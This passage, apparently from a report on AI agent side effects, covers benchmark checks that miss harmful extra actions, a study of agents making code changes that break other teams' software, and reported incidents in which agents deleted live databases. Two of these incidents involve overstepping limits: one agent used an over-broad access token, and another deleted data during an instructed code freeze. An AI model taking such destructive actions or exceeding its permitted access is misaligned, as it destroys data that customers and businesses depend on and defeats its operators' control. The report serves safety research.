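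Developers also use such checks as rewards in training. Abrich identifies three training methods that would give a run with the duplicate payment request the same reward as a correct one. The reward would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates, which is the indifference that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes.

In WorkArena, agents fill in business forms in a browser. The check compares the requested fields with the saved record and relies on a script in the page to detect changes to other fields. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases what the script recorded. All 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field passed when the check ran once, after submission. Running the check after every field caught more of these runs, but it still missed all eight that filled in an extra text or reference field last. The saved record contained the extra value, so comparing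 every field could have found it.

Both checks were much better at catching errors in the requested work. They rejected every run with missing or wrong work, except for nine in which the form's default value was already correct. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checks' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make changes that the checks miss. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed, though not necessarily because of the repeated call.

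A full comparison of the final data with the expected data would close both gaps, provided it allowed for differences such as timestamps and for tasks with several correct results. But it couldn't detect harm that leaves no trace in the data.

| Harm | Depends on earlier steps? | Appears in the final data? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a customer's record | No | Yes |
| It sends a second payment request for one dinner | Yes | Yes |
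| It sends a password to an outside website | No | No |
| It charges a customer twice, then refunds one charge | Yes | Not in the customer's balance |

Whether a harm can be detected from the final data therefore doesn't depend on whether it is Markovian. The duplicate request can be found with a simple count, even though that harm depends on history. Leaking the password takes only one action, but the final data can't reveal it because nothing in the user's own data changes. Klassen and McIlraith's proposal to add up changes at every step would catch the temporary double charge, but not the leaked password. Detecting the leak requires a log of what the agent sent and to whom.

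### Favours that break another team's software

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies side effects between language-model agents. Two agents share a codebase, and one sometimes needs a change to a file that the other owns. The change counts as a favour if the owner makes it without review. The experiments include "trap" tasks, where the obvious change breaks software belonging to an absent team but a safe alternative exists.

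In one such task, an agent needs its service to handle 1,000 items per page. The obvious solution is to raise a shared limit from 100 to 1,000, but this also changes the limit for every other service, and the tests the agent can run don't reveal the damage. The safe solution is to add a separate setting for the agent's service.

Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm. The share was below 2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ranged from 25% to 75% for the other three, depending on the conditions. The researchers then tried to reduce the harm with a penalty and with two kinds of feedback after each task. If something had broken, "raw" feedback listed the files changed in the last round, and "causal" feedback identified the code responsible. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

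| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

Causal feedback gave the lowest share of harmful favours, but the penalty led to slightly fewer in total because the agents helped each other less. With causal feedback, the agents got more work done for about the same amount of harm. These tests used one model, GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs of ten tasks per condition. The penalty also came with repeated feedback about harm, so its own effect is unknown.

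The harm in this benchmark is Markovian if the state includes all the code, because raising the shared limit breaks the other service whatever the agents did before. The agents lack a feature that records which other services depend on the setting. But they remember earlier tasks, so feedback about one broken service can make them more careful with the next shared file, much as a robot can infer from wheel slips that it is probably on a rug.

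### Deleted databases

Agents working on ordinary tasks have destroyed data in several reported incidents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls such events "destructive side effects" when they are a by-product of a legitimate goal. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three such incidents.

| Incident | Task | What the agent did | What saved the data |
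|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | Deleted the live database during a code freeze | The platform's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Moving cloud infrastructure | Destroyed the live database and its automatic snapshots | A snapshot held by Amazon's support team |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Work in a test environment | Deleted the storage volume with the live database and its backups | The cloud provider's own backups |

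The PocketOS case is the clearest example of harm from a single action. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, one call removed the database and backups, and customers lost reservations. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's intended purpose required.

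In a reply quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's account of its own earlier choice doesn't prove what caused that choice, but the guess would fit the evidence. The missing information was whether the volume held live data, which is a fact about the present.

The DataTalks.Club agent ran a single command that removes the cloud resources listed in a file, and the file was out of date. This is what Krentsel and colleagues call a model gap. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar mix-up, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

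The Replit case is less clear-cut. The AI Incident Database's entry, as cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), refers to "unauthorized destructive commands", so there may have been more than one. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the agent had also been told repeatedly not to change anything, so whether it disobeyed depends on earlier events. But deleting the live data would have been harmful even without those instructions. *SNARE* (2026) cites a loss of 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies.

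All four cases therefore look like harm from one action, or from a few actions that were each destructive. The earlier steps led the agent to the deletion, but they aren't why it did damage. Checking whether the database was live or requiring confirmation might have helped, but a splash counter wouldn't have. In the three cases in the table, a backup that the agent couldn't reach limited the loss. After the PocketOS incident, the cloud provider also changed its service to delay deletions, which is another example of changing the agent's surroundings.

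### What incident reports can't show

Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* collects cases involving robots and other products from news articles and research papers, partly to help researchers move beyond grid worlds. One entry describes a Roomba vacuum that chipped paint off the bottoms of doors while cleaning in 2016. A single bump can chip paint, but an owner may forgive one chip and object after a month of them. The entry doesn't record how many bumps there were, so we can't tell whether the owner objected to one action or many. The self-driving cars that stopped for seagulls in Boston are easier to classify, because each stop depended only on what was in front of the car.

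None of these collections can show how often side effects happen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents selected from 3,754 records in two public databases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on problems that users reported on GitHub. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, which nobody has reported. The reports are more useful for studying how harm comes about, as in CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which identifies six mechanisms.

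The records also capture obvious harm more reliably than harm that is easy to miss. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates harm that someone suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible, which removes one source of confusion, but somebody still has to notice the harm and report it. A company notices within minutes that its database has gone, but a customer who receives the same email twice will probably delete one copy, and the agent that sent both will usually have reported success. Duplicate emails could be far more common than deleted databases and still hardly appear in the records.
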